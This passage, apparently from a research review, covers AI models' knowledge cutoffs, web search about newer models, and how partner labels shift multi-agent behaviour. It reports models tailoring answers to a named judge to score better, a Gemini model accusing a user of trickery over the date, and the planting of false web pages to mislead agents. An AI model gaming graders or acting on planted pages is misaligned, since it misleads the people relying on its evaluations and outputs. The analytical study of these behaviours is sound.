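xAI took a different approach with Grok 4. Willison, under the username simonw (2025), posted a copy of its prompt in July 2025. It told Grok that its knowledge was "continuously updated", with no strict cutoff. xAI's documentation from September 2026 contradicts this. It gives Grok 4.7 a cutoff of May 2026 and explains that without search tools, Grok knows nothing beyond its training data. xAI may have removed the line by then, but Grok 4 had a cutoff as well, which xAI put at November 2024.

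The prompt's claim makes some sense for Grok as a product, because the prompt also describes tools for searching X, the social network. The claim is harmful when search fails or the model doesn't use it. A model that treats its knowledge as current should expect to have heard of nearly every real model. That assumption produced the 31% in the calculation above, and it would give the model good reason, based on false information, to dismiss a new name as fake.

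### Whether the instructions work

The closest thing to a test is in FinDendro. Qian and colleagues told models to assume it was the last day of the month before the one in question, then asked for a prediction. The models could again say whether or not they already knew the outcome.

| Model | Claims to know, without and with the date | Correct, without and with the date |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39% → 1% | 76% → 75% |
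| GPT-4o | 33% → 4% | 43% → 44% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 63% → 0% | 41% → 41% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37% → 46% | 44% → 43% |

A date in the prompt can therefore change what a model claims to know, though not always in the intended direction. The date left accuracy almost unchanged, since it can't add or remove knowledge. In this experiment the date was in the past, so a model that stopped claiming knowledge was acting on a false premise. Anthropic gives Claude the true date, which is later than its cutoff, so that Claude will allow for events it missed. GPT-5's response suggests that some models would also adjust their claims when given a true, later date, but the experiment doesn't show this.

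Changing the stated date may also leave some of the model's behaviour unchanged. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* distinguishes the year a model gives when asked from the year implied by the associations it learned in its main training. Methods that updated the stated year had little effect on these associations, which depend on separate mechanisms. A model could therefore give today's date correctly and still treat last month's release as implausible.

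A direct test would be to ask a language model about real recent models and invented ones, with and without Claude's instructions. The invented names are necessary because a model that accepts every name would seem to recognise new models if the list contained only real ones. The instructions should lead the tested model to give the same answer about both, because it can't tell a plausible fake from a model released last week without search.

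## What web search can and cannot tell a model about a newer one

A model with a search tool can often find out whether an unfamiliar name belongs to a real model. To do this, it has to recognise that its training data may be out of date, decide to search, write a query, find the right page among the results and rely on that page over its training data. Researchers have measured failures at most of these steps, though mainly with questions about news, sport and finance.

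### Deciding to search

In *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers*, Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026) gave five commercial models 200 multiple-choice questions about details in news articles from November 17 and 18, 2025, after the models' cutoffs. Another 200 questions covered well-known facts. Each model could use its developer's own search tool, and an ideal model would have searched only for the news questions. The search records looked reliable for three of the models.

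| Model | Searched, news with a time cue | Searched, news without one | Searched, well-known facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 98% | 82% | 1% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 99% | 77% | 1% |
| Mistral Small | 34% | 2% | 0% |

A time cue is a year or a word such as "recent". GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched less without one, and Mistral Small hardly searched at all. Another model's name contains no time cue, so the middle column is the better guide to what a model would do with such a name.

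Mistral Small often seemed to recognise that it lacked information but did not search for it. It answered 152 news questions without searching, and its answer to 90 of them was "not enough information". When it did search, it was right 38 times out of 39. It may have searched less because it was instructed to search only for current information or obscure facts. Grok had the same instruction, but GPT-5 mini did not, because of a mistake in the researchers' code.

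An agent fixing a spreadsheet or negotiating a price has less reason to search for its partner's name than a model answering a quiz about that name, because the agent sees the name only in a line at the bottom of a message. Pathirage and Srijomkwan did not measure whether a model looks up a name that nobody has asked about.

Familiar names may be especially unlikely to prompt a search. In *Closing the knowledge gap with agent skills*, Schmid and McDonald (2026) tested Google's Gemini models on 117 requests for code that uses the Gemini API, the interface through which programs call those models. An answer failed if it used one of Google's old software kits. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash each passed 6.8% of the time, and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 28% of the time. Conffab's *Building SDKs in the Agentic Era*, a summary of a conference talk, describes earlier Gemini models that also wrote the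 names of defunct models into their code.

Google's fix was to give the model the information directly, in a short instruction file called a skill. The *Gemini API Development Skill* (2026) states "Your knowledge is outdated", lists the current models and gives the address of the documentation. With the skill, Gemini 3.1 Pro's pass rate rose to 96.6%, according to The Decoder's *Google's new Gemini API Agent Skill patches the knowledge gap*. A week later, Nguyen (2026), in *Improve coding agents’ performance with Gemini API Docs MCP and Agent Skills*, reported a pass rate of 96.3% when Google combined the skill with a live connection to its documentation. This combination used 63% fewer tokens per correct answer than a plain request.

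Of the measured cases, this is the closest to a model learning about newer models from supplied text, and the gain is very large. But the skill names the current software kits, and answers passed if they didn't use the old ones, so the test was almost bound to show an improvement. The test also can't separate the effect of the warning from that of the list or the documentation. Schmid and McDonald add that users must update the skill by hand, so old copies could eventually do more harm than good.

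### Writing the query and finding the right page

Suzgun and colleagues measured how accurately models answer questions when they do search the web. Over two weeks in February 2026, they asked six chatbots 2,100 five-option questions in six languages, with each question based on a BBC article from the same day. Accuracy was 95.6% for Gemini 3 Flash, 85.0% for GPT-5 and 69.0% for the older GPT-4o mini. In a smaller trial, accuracy fell from 87% to about 71% when the researchers removed the answer options. An agent looking up its partner would also have no answer options.

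Three language models then sorted the 1,497 errors by cause.

| Cause | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| Found nothing relevant, or too little | 38.8% |
| Found a related source with different details | 32.7% |
| Gave the answer in an unusable format | 9.2% |
| Overrode the source with its own reasoning or beliefs | 8.2% |
| Attached a fact to the wrong person, organisation or place | 4.5% |
| Misread the right source | 3.3% |
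| Confused dates or gave outdated information | 1.8% |
| Dropped a qualifier such as "proposed" | 1.5% |

Models that reached the right source seldom misread it. Anyone looking up a new AI model may well mistake a related source for the right one, because the model's predecessors have similar names and many more pages about them. A search for the price of Claude Haiku 5.5 could easily return the price of Claude Haiku 4.5, and an agent that repeated it would be quoting a genuine page about the wrong model.

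The chatbots were least accurate in Hindi, at 79%, compared with 89–91% in the other languages. When answering Hindi questions, they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. Chatbots could similarly rely on English sources about a new model from a Chinese lab when the fullest account of it is in Chinese, though the study did not test Chinese.

A query can also contain a mistake. Suzgun and colleagues changed one detail in each of a set of real news questions, for example by attributing a figure to the wrong organisation, and gave them to four of the chatbots. Grok 4's accuracy fell from 96% to 70%, and GPT-5's from 88% to 19%, when random guessing would give about 17%. GPT-5 accepted the false detail 64% of the time. Claude 4.5 Sonnet noticed 78% of the false details but was still right only 46% of the time. An agent would be searching with this kind of question if its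 partner gave it a slightly wrong name or the wrong developer.

The choice of search tool can matter as much as the choice of model. In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models 144 difficult questions with fast-changing answers, and tried two of the models with several search tools.

| Search tool | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.8-27B |
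|---|---|---|
| None | 48.6% | 16.7% |
| DuckDuckGo | 36.1% | 31.9% |
| Tavily | 41.0% | 40.3% |
| Claude's web search | 43.1% | 47.2% |
| OpenAI's web search | 70.1% | 42.4% |

GPT-5.4 did worse with three of the four tools than with none. Its training data runs to August 2025 and 117 of the questions refer to 2025 or earlier, so it could answer many of them from memory, and poor search results may have displaced those answers. Qwen3.8-27B could answer few of the questions from memory and improved with every tool. An agent looking up a model released after its own training cutoff is closer to Qwen's position, because it remembers little correct information that poor results could displace.

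### Choosing between pages that disagree

Search results often contain the right page alongside others that contradict it. To test how much this matters, Hu and colleagues took questions that GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had got wrong and asked them again, first with only the correct pages and then with the other search results added. If a model answered correctly from the correct pages alone but failed when the others were added, the extra pages had distracted it.

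Distraction or misreading contributed to 88.9% of GPT-5.4's failures and all of Gemini's. Bad queries or missing pages contributed to 27.8% of GPT-5.4's failures and 23.1% of Gemini's. A single failure could count in both categories. The samples are small, since the percentages and significance tests are consistent with 18 reviewed failures for GPT-5.4 and 26 for Gemini.

Suzgun and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion, attributing 71.5% of errors to retrieval. The two studies disagree partly because they count errors differently. If a chatbot finds a related article and answers from it, Suzgun and colleagues count one retrieval error. Hu and colleagues would add the missing article, run the model again, and also record a distraction if it still used the wrong article. The studies also ask different kinds of questions. A news question usually depends on one detail in one article, while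 many of Hu and colleagues' questions require a model to combine several pages, and some come from a set written to be too hard for strong models. Looking up a new model's developer is more like answering a news question, while working out whether the model is better than an older one at checking code is more like answering the harder questions.

Hu and colleagues then built fixed sets of pages, each including the correct ones, to see which kinds of wrong page mislead a model most.

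| Pages supplied | GPT-5.4 mini | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct pages only | 70.8% | 70.1% |
| With outdated pages | 64.6% | 63.9% |
| With outdated and off-target pages | 55.6% | 61.8% |
| With false pages as well, web addresses shown | 43.1% | 43.1% |
| With false pages as well, web addresses hidden | 34.0% | 34.7% |

An off-target page answers a slightly different question, such as one about the United States when the original was about the world. The false pages were either old articles with a new date or correct articles in which a language model had changed a name or figure. The amount of text stayed roughly the same, so the kind of page caused most of the drop.

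The models relied heavily on dates and web addresses. When Hu and colleagues swapped the web addresses of true and false pages without changing the text, accuracy fell by another 23.6 points. Many of the false pages had suspicious addresses, such as one containing "totally-real-news", and somebody planting a false page about a new AI model would choose a more convincing one. The results with hidden addresses may therefore be more realistic. Asking a model to judge each page before answering helped, raising GPT-5.4 mini's accuracy from 43.1% to 57.6% with addresses shown and from 34.0% to 43.1% with them hidden.

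### When a page contradicts memory

A model may find the right page and still answer from memory. Estimates of how often this happens vary widely. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares two studies. In the first, from 2021, researchers swapped a name in the supplied passage, and models kept their remembered answer 47% of the time. In the second, from 2024, models followed the supplied text 96% of the time. The paper attributes the difference to the quality of the evidence, because the 2024 passages were fluent and coherent, whereas a swapped name can make a passage read oddly. The amount of evidence also matters. In another study, models given 50 to 100 passages fell back on memory less than 3.6% of the time.

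In Suzgun and colleagues' evaluation, models overrode their sources in 123 of 12,600 answers, or about 1%. Overriding sources caused 21.2% of Gemini 3 Pro's errors, a much higher share than for the other models. But Gemini 3 Pro made few errors, so this comes to about 28 of its 2,100 answers, or 1.3%. The published figures are consistent with GPT-5 having the same rate.

Models also make the opposite mistake. *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (2026) tested models on scientific questions and found that, on average, 6.7% of the answers they got right from memory became wrong after retrieval. This figure can't be compared directly with the 1%, which is a share of all answers, not just correct ones. Together, the two results suggest that current models are at least as likely to trust a bad page too much as a good page too little, which makes planted pages a more serious concern than models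 ignoring good ones.

A language model may have trouble using a page about a new version of a model it already knows, even when the page is plainly written. *MemoReason* (2026) tested models' reasoning about documents in which varying shares of the names had been replaced with invented ones. Accuracy fell as the share of invented names rose towards half, then partly recovered as it approached 100%. The paper attributes the low point to conflict between what the models remembered about the familiar names and what the documents said about them. An article on Claude Haiku 5.5 also mixes the familiar with the new, because it gives new information about Anthropic and Haiku, which the model already associates with older facts. An article about an unknown company's first model would produce less conflict, but the model would also have less background knowledge to help it understand the article.

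### The Gemini 3 episode

On November 17, 2025, the day before Google released Gemini 3, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried the model. He wrote in a post, quoted in The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion*, that it "refused to believe me that it is 2025". He tried repeatedly to prove the date, and Gemini accused him of trickery. Many news reports covered the exchange, including Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* (2025).

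Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* explains that the model's main training data ended in 2024 and that it had no internet connection while it argued with Karpathy about the date. Once he gave it access to current information, Gemini accepted the date, expressed astonishment and apologised.

The episode shows that a model can reject a true statement and the user's evidence for it, then accept the statement after using its own search tool. One conversation can't show how often this happens or why the search changed the answer. Gemini may give more weight to search results than to a user's claims, or it may have needed more evidence than Karpathy could provide by hand. A simple test would be to give a model the same articles twice, once pasted in by the user and once as search results.

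Other anecdotes suggest that the episode was not isolated. In the forum thread *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a user reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the right date in Google's web app but kept giving May 2024 in AI Studio, Google's site for developers. Another participant attributed the difference to the web app's tools. The post *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* describes Gemini 3 editing a newsletter about recent AI events and treating them, in its visible reasoning, as "a purely fictional scenario". In *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future*, a user complains that a Gemini coding agent invented links for a web page, while the Gemini web app supplied real ones.

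All of these involve Google's models, but Pathirage and Srijomkwan's results show a similar problem with Claude 3.5 Haiku. It answered "not enough information" to 79 news questions after apparently searching, and in 31 of those cases the reason it gave mentioned a "future" or "fictional" date. The researchers suspect that a fault in their set-up kept the search results from reaching the final answer.

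If a partner introduces itself as a model released last month, the agent may not believe it, as with Karpathy, until the agent has run its own search.

### What public pages reveal about a new model

An agent that searches for a new model by name can usually find several kinds of page.

| Page | Usually contains | Usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's documentation | Exact name, release date, price, often the knowledge cutoff | Weaknesses, comparisons with rivals |
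| System card or model card | Benchmark results, safety tests, some known faults | Ordinary conversations |
| Published instructions | Rules on tone and wording, corrected facts | Instructions that other companies write for their agents |
| Reviews | Impressions of character, strengths and failures | Systematic measurements |
| Researchers' datasets | Samples of output, often with the prompts | Models released since the data was collected |

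Reviews are often the best source on how a model behaves. *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine*, for example, accepts that the model's excellent benchmark results are real but argues that they give an incomplete picture of it. An agent working with Gemini 3 Pro would learn more from that title than from benchmark scores about how far to trust the model's agreement.

Published instructions can reveal a model's verbal habits, but they are easy to misread. Willison found that Anthropic had told Claude Opus 4.6 to avoid the words "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward", and had dropped the rule for Opus 4.7, presumably because the new model no longer overused them. Opus 4.6 may seldom write "genuinely" in Anthropic's own apps, but an agent that another company has built on it doesn't receive the rule and may use the word often.

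The published text is also incomplete. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that, for current models, the company publishes one version, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. Willison notes that the published text omits the descriptions of Claude's tools, which he got by asking Claude. Suzgun and colleagues tested five leading systems and could find quotable instructions for only two, Grok and Claude.

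These pages rarely provide enough ordinary output to learn a model's style. Reviewers quote a few answers, often chosen because they are unusual, and may leave out the prompts. Dietrich's ten labelled examples per model came from the same task as the texts to be identified, but a search is unlikely to find examples of a new model doing the same task as the agent's partner. Datasets from researchers come closest to filling this gap, but researchers have to collect them after the model is released.

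Coverage of a new model is thinnest in the first days after its release. Goldman (2025), reporting for *Fortune* on the morning Google released Gemini 3, describes weeks of social media hype and vague posts, followed by an early leak of the model card with its benchmark results. An agent searching that morning would have found Google's own figures and a lot of excitement, and would have needed to recognise that Karpathy was joking when he said the model "can talk to your cat".

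Promotional pages are a lasting problem because developers choose which results to publish. Google's 96.3% figure for its documentation tools, for example, comes from its own test. Such figures may well be accurate, but they tend to cover tasks the product does well, so an agent that reads only the launch page will probably overestimate the model it is working with.

Planted falsehoods would do more damage. Someone could publish a page claiming that a new model always checks its arithmetic, so that other agents stop checking it, or that it accepts the first price it is offered. Hu and colleagues always included the correct pages in their tests, and their results suggest that false pages could still mislead current models. Two days after a release, there may be no independent page to contradict a false one.

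### A partner with a name and a partner without one

The agent in the earlier example, which runs on GPT-6 Astra and has training data ending in April 2026, might receive a message from Claude Haiku 5.5 in November.

If the message is signed, the agent can search for "Claude Haiku 5.5" and, with some luck, immediately find Anthropic's documentation, which shows whether the model exists and who makes it. A second search, for reviews, may turn up its known weaknesses. The two searches take a few seconds and give the agent a usable profile of the model.

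Search can't confirm that a message signed with a model's name came from that model. Some models call themselves by other models' names, and Parikh found a service that apparently sold one model under another's name. If a different model signed as Claude Haiku 5.5, a search for that name would turn up a convincing, detailed profile of the wrong model.

If the message is unsigned, the agent has nothing obvious to search for. Searching for its text will find nothing, because the partner has only just written it. The agent can look up recent releases and learn that Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and several others have appeared since April. This adds both the right answer and wrong ones to the list of candidates, and gives the agent no reason to prefer any of them.

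The agent can also look for descriptions of each candidate's habits. Suppose that ten models are equally likely to have written the message, which contains the word "genuinely", and that a review mentions one model's fondness for it. If the word appears in 30% of that model's messages and 10% of the others', the probability that this model wrote the message rises from 10% to

(0.1 × 0.3) / (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 25%.

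A second, unrelated habit of the same strength would raise it to 50%. These percentages are invented. Real reviews almost never give such rates, and without them the agent can't tell a distinctive habit from one that most models share. GPT-5 mistook a shared habit for a distinctive one when it took "not merely X but Y" for a sign of Claude.

Some clues in a message are easier to look up than style. In Suzgun and colleagues' evaluation, only the Gemini models cited their sources through redirect links from Google's Vertex AI Search. An agent that received such a link could search for its format and conclude that the sender was probably a Gemini model, possibly one newer than the agent's training data. The names of a partner's tools may also help. One of the tools Claude listed for Willison was called "recommend_claude_apps". But an agent built by another company would have different tools,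 and it might be instructed not to list them.

Web search can help most with an unsigned message by finding a way to get samples to compare with it, either from a published dataset or by prompting each candidate model.

| | Signed message | Unsigned message |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent can search for | The name | Recent releases, unusual links or tool names |
| Likely result | A profile of the named model | A longer list of candidates, descriptions of habits, perhaps samples |
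| Remaining doubt | Whether the signature is true | Which candidate wrote the message |

### How to test identification with search

No published experiment seems to have compared how well models identify one another with and without search. Neither Choi and colleagues nor Desai and colleagues gave the models doing the identifying a search tool.

A good test would use identifiers with known cutoffs and three kinds of target: older models, new versions of familiar families, and first models from new companies. Each identifier would read the same unsigned texts under several conditions:

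- no search and no list of candidates
- a list of candidates with release dates
- free use of a search tool
- free use of a search tool, with pages containing samples of the targets' output removed
- a set of labelled samples and no search

Comparing free search with the list of candidates would show whether search does more than supply names. Removing the pages with samples would show how much of any gain comes from descriptions alone. The labelled samples would indicate how well the identifier could do if a search found everything it needed. The researchers would also have to keep the test texts off the web, or an identifier might find them.

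A parallel set of signed messages, some with false or invented names, would test how well models look up a partner and whether they notice when a signature doesn't fit. Repeating the test a day, a week and three months after each target model's release would show how quickly web search becomes useful.

If search raised accuracy on newer targets from 15%, roughly Choi and colleagues' figure, to 25%, the test would need about 250 texts in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. That calculation assumes the texts are independent, so it underestimates the number needed when many come from the same model. Ten texts from each of 25 new models would therefore be much more informative than 125 from each of two. Recording every query and every page opened would also show which step failed, for instance whether an identifier never searched or found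 a good description but still answered "GPT".

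## How models behave when they are told who their partner is

Suppose the agent running on GPT-6 Astra reads the signature "Claude Haiku 5.5" and accepts it as accurate. It could use information it has about that model, for example by spelling out each step of a calculation because Claude Haiku 5.5 is small. It could also react to the name alone, for example by giving less weight to messages from a partner outside the GPT family.

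The training cutoff matters much more for adapting to a partner's traits than for reacting to its name. Without a search, the agent knows nothing specific about the strengths and weaknesses of Claude Haiku 5.5, which is newer than the agent's training data. But it can still tell from the name that its partner isn't a GPT model, however new that partner is.

Researchers study both kinds of behaviour by disclosing the partner's identity in the prompt, so the model doesn't have to infer it. They then compare the results with those from a prompt that omits the identity.

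### Explaining to a named solver and writing for a named judge

Choi and colleagues tested whether models adapt their explanations to a named partner. One model, the sender, wrote guidance on a mathematics problem for another, the solver. The prompt either named the solver or called it "another agent". Four senders and six solvers worked through 100 medium-difficulty competition problems three times.

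Telling senders the solver's name raised accuracy by up to 10% for the weaker solvers, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.3 70B, and made almost no difference for strong ones such as DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3. Senders given a weak solver's name wrote more structured explanations, for instance with bullet points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was an exception among the senders, because its guidance worked about equally well with and without the name, perhaps since it explains things clearly to every solver.

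The 10% gain is the largest among 24 sender-solver pairs, so luck probably contributed to it. Choi and colleagues conclude that the senders were aware of the weaker solvers' limits, but this is doubtful for Llama 3.3, which came out after every known training cutoff in the paper. The senders may have guessed its limits from its name, which includes a familiar model family and the model's size.

DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 are newer still. They were the strongest solvers and also the least likely to be covered in the senders' training data. Choi and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement to the solvers' strength. The senders may also have had no useful information about them, since the name "DeepSeek R1" doesn't indicate that the model reasons at length before it answers.

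Giving senders a false name for their partner would have helped to separate these explanations. If a sender wrote equally helpful guidance for GPT-4o-mini when the prompt called it Mistral 7B, the name would be acting as an instruction to explain things simply, and "your partner is a weak model" might work just as well.

The gains were also larger when the sender and solver were the same model or came from the same family, as when o4-mini explained problems to GPT-4o-mini. Choi and colleagues suggest that senders may draw on implicit knowledge of themselves, or that solvers may find text by a related model easier to follow. Easier text would raise accuracy whether or not the sender knew the solver's name, so it can't explain why the name helped.

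Another experiment tested whether models write differently when they are told the judge's name. Developers often use one model to grade another's answers, and a model that tailors its answers to the grader can look better than it is. Each model answered questions from Chatbot Arena, a collection of real user conversations, once with the judge's name and once without. The judge then picked the answer it preferred. Choi and colleagues divided the number of wins for answers written with the name by the number for answers written without it, so a ratio above 1 means the name helped.

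Most ratios were above 1. The main exception was DeepSeek, which generally adapted little to named judges and had a ratio of 0.63 when it was its own judge. A ratio of r means winning r/(1 + r) of the decided comparisons, so DeepSeek's answers won only 39% of them when it was told that it would be the judge.

Choi and colleagues sampled 100 questions. With that many comparisons, a judge with no real preference will usually produce a ratio between 0.67 and 1.5. A single ratio of 1.2 is therefore weak evidence of one, and even DeepSeek's 0.63 is only just outside the range that chance would explain. The fact that most of the ratios are above 1 is better evidence.

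DeepSeek was also the hardest judge to adapt to, while Llama was one of the easiest. Choi and colleagues suggest that the two judges' release dates may explain the difference, presumably because the other models' training data was more likely to cover Llama. This would be a direct effect of the training cutoff on behaviour, but the evidence comes from only two judges, which also differ in many other ways.

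In a third case study, on safety, disclosing the partner's identity made no significant difference overall.

### What it is worth to know a partner's traits

Models differ widely in how they treat a partner. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 standard games. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 points and the other gets nothing.

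Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. People cooperate about 37% of the time when they play such a game once. The models behaved much more alike in auctions and other competitive games, so a partner's identity matters mainly when players can gain from trust.

Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after its partner cooperated and 4.5% of the time after its partner defected. GPT-5 Nano's rates were 2.1% and 1.0%. These rates can be used to estimate what an agent would earn over ten rounds with each model.

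| Partner | Agent always cooperates | Agent always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28 points | 16 points |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1 point | 10 points |

An agent that mistook one of these models for the other would lose about 10 points. The estimate is rough because Affonso's rates combine several games and the models' behaviour changed towards the end.

However, an agent can also learn from what its partner does. If it cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move, at the same rates it scores within about a point of the better total against either model, without knowing which one it faces. Similarly, Za, Panos and Čuhel's *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* used a model's choices in 5–10 scenarios to predict its behaviour in new ones, and accounted for about half the variation (an average R² of 0.51).

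Knowing a partner beforehand is therefore most useful in a single deal, or when the partner's behaviour is about to change. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87% of the time in the first round and more than half the time in every round up to the ninth, but never in the tenth, when its partner could no longer retaliate. A partner could not have predicted this from its first nine moves.

Knowing an older model can also mislead an agent about its successor. These are the cooperation rates for three generations of two model lines.

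| Line | Oldest tested | Next | Newest tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Mini models | 50.3% (GPT-4o mini) | 38.5% (GPT-4.1 mini) | 6.3% (GPT-5 Mini) |
| Google's Flash models | 8.3% (Gemini 2.0) | 28.5% (Gemini 2.5) | 56.8% (Gemini 3) |

An agent that had read only about the oldest pair would expect OpenAI's model to be the more cooperative partner, which would be wrong for the newest pair. Guessing a new model's traits from its family name, as the senders may have done with Llama 3.3, can therefore be worse than having no expectation.

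In Affonso's figures, GPT-5 Mini defects roughly twice as often as GPT-4o mini and cooperates an eighth as often. Affonso therefore overstates the effect of upgrading by writing that a company would get a model that defects 33 times more often.

Some of the other comparisons are also less reliable than they seem, because nine frontier models, including Claude Opus 4.6, played only against fixed strategies, while the 16 others also played one another. A model that returns cooperation will cooperate less if it meets more defectors, so part of the gap in cooperation between Claude's Haiku models (about 40%) and its larger ones (about 70%) may come from their opponents. Differences in opponents can't explain GPT-5 Nano's result, because that model defected whatever its partner did.

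The players in these games knew only that their opponent was another player. The results show what an agent could gain from knowing its partner's traits, but not whether models would use that knowledge.

*Strangers to Themselves* compared models' predictions of their own behaviour with what they did in nine evaluations, and found a correlation of 0.04. The correlation rose to 0.24 when the models could see the exact test items, but asking them about "capable AI agents in general" did just as well, at 0.28. An agent that learns its partner is the same model therefore gains little reliable information about what the partner will do. This also counts against the idea that senders explained things better to related models because they knew themselves, although a model might write in a way that suits related models without being able to describe its own behaviour.

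### Trusting an answer because of who gave it

A label can change a model's behaviour even when it contains no information about traits. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026, *LLMs Trust Their Own*) first had 12 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families answer multiple-choice questions alone. For each model, they kept only the questions it had answered correctly and asked them again, this time showing it the answers of seven other participants, who all chose the same wrong option. They measured conformity as the share of these questions on which the model switched to that option.

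Without labels, average conformity was 13.3%. In other trials, the researchers added a sentence telling the model which group it belonged to, and labelled each participant with a group.

| Labels | Wrong majority from the model's own group | Wrong majority from the other group |
|---|---|---|
| Blue or Green | 16.4% | 4.2% |
| AI or human | 17.4% | 11.8% |
| The model's own family or GPT | 16.4% | 6.9% |

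Models were more than twice as likely to adopt a wrong answer from their own family as the same wrong answer from GPT models. This did not require any knowledge of GPT, since labelling the groups with meaningless colours produced an even larger difference. Praise for GPT in the training data may even have made models less dismissive, because it gave them some reason to take a GPT majority seriously, which they would not have for a majority from "Group Green".

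People show the same pattern more strongly. In a 1990 study that Soffer and colleagues based their own on, conformity was 32% without groups, 58% when the majority came from a person's own group and 8% when it came from another group.

The evidence that models discount the views of models from other families is stronger than the evidence that they favour models from their own. Conformity rose from 13.3% to 16.4% when the majority came from the model's own family, but the rise was not statistically significant. It becomes significant when Llama 3.2 3B is excluded, a small model that conformed 40.8% of the time without labels and less with any label. The researchers excluded that model after seeing its results, so the significant result deserves some caution.

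Average conformity rose from 16.7% to 21.4% when the wrong majority came from the model's own group and the only participant with the right answer came from the other. In a system that mixes models from different companies, a correct objection from another company's model could therefore make an agent more likely to accept a mistake made by models from its own company.

Most of these effects disappeared when the models explained their reasoning before answering. Conformity without labels fell to 6.7%, and neither group's average differed significantly from that. Only the colours still had an effect, and it was small, with 8.0% conformity for the model's own colour and 4.8% for the other. Many current agents reason before they act, so the table probably overstates how much labels would affect them. The tested models are also fairly old and small, with at most 72 billion parameters.

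Soffer and colleagues also described the participants as "safety-aligned" or not. When the prompt didn't mention the model's own status, a wrong majority described as safety-aligned raised conformity to 19.6%, and one described as not safety-aligned lowered it to 6.2%. This label does describe a trait, but the models had no evidence for it beyond the prompt. A claim about a partner can therefore influence a model even when nothing in its training data supports the claim, whether or not the claim is true.

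### How labels divide a group

Labels can also affect whom agents cooperate with in a larger group. Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026), in *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, put 9, 12 or 25 agents from three to five open model families in a group. In one game, Leader Election, the group had 20 rounds to give at least 75% of its votes to one agent. In the other, Exclusion, the agents voted to remove one another until only a few remained. Each agent voted once per round and sent its vote and a short message to two others of its choice. The group succeeded or failed as a whole, so no agent gained by favouring others from its own model family.

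The researchers measured influence by how often an agent adopted a vote that another had sent it. For agents i and j,

influence of i on j = (times j next voted as i had) / (times i wrote to j and j was still in the game).

A standard algorithm then sorted the agents into clusters based on their matching votes. The researchers compared these clusters with the model families on a scale where 0 means no more overlap than chance and 1 means an exact match.

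| What the agents saw | Compared with | Leader Election | Exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No labels | True families | 0.02–0.08 | 0.02–0.08 |
| True family names | True families | 0.24–0.53 | 0.55–0.76 |
| Shuffled family names | Names shown | 0.18–0.35 | 0.55–0.69 |
| Shuffled family names | True families | 0.04–0.18 | 0.03–0.29 |

When the researchers shuffled the names, every agent was falsely labelled, both to the others and to itself. A Qwen model labelled as Gemma mostly sided with others labelled as Gemma. The agents found messages from models in their true family slightly more predictable, but this did not determine whose votes they adopted. When the researchers replaced family names with colours such as teal and coral, the agents still split into groups, and in one Exclusion setting the overlap between these groups and the colour labels reached 0.95.

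These divisions hurt performance. Across the two games, groups with true labels used on average 30% more rounds and 55% more tokens than unlabelled groups, and succeeded 81% of the time rather than 96%. In Exclusion with 12 agents, labelled groups succeeded 61% as often as unlabelled ones.

Agents may have been trying to coordinate as well as showing favouritism. The games gave them no reason to prefer one candidate to another, so a shared label could have been a convenient way to choose one. An agent might think "let's all back a Gemma model", but this fails if others are doing the same with Qwen.

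Del Giudice and colleagues partly answer this with a third experiment, in which agents discussed difficult science questions and the elected leader's answer counted as the group's. This gave agents a good reason to choose a candidate by the quality of its answer. Labels still produced clusters, with overlaps of 0.28–0.40 for true family names, and the groups answered correctly about 10% less often. But the agents still had to elect a leader, and the study included no closed models, so it is unclear how far the result applies to other kinds of teamwork.

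### An effect too small to confirm

The best evidence from a system built for actual use is much less dramatic. *Peer Identity Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Evaluation* (Dietrich, 2026) studied a system where three models score political statements for factual argument, respect and emotional appeal. If their scores differ too much, each model sees the others' names, scores and reasons, and may revise its own scores.

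Dietrich measured how far each model moved towards its peers. For one score,

signal = (new score − old score) × sign(peers' average − old score).

If a model first gives a score of 0, its peers average −0.5, and it then changes its score to −1, the signal is +1. If it raised its score instead, the signal would be negative. The effect of identity is the average signal when names are visible minus the average when all names are removed, including the name of the model that checked facts beforehand.

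| Models in the three roles | Names visible | Names removed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.239 | 0.208 | +0.030 |
| All Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.469 | 0.432 | +0.037 |
| All GPT-5.2 | 0.653 | 0.566 | +0.087 |
| One of each | 0.391 | 0.422 | −0.031 |

Dietrich concludes that showing names makes models of the same kind defer to one another more and models in a mixed group defer less, but acknowledges that none of the differences is statistically significant.

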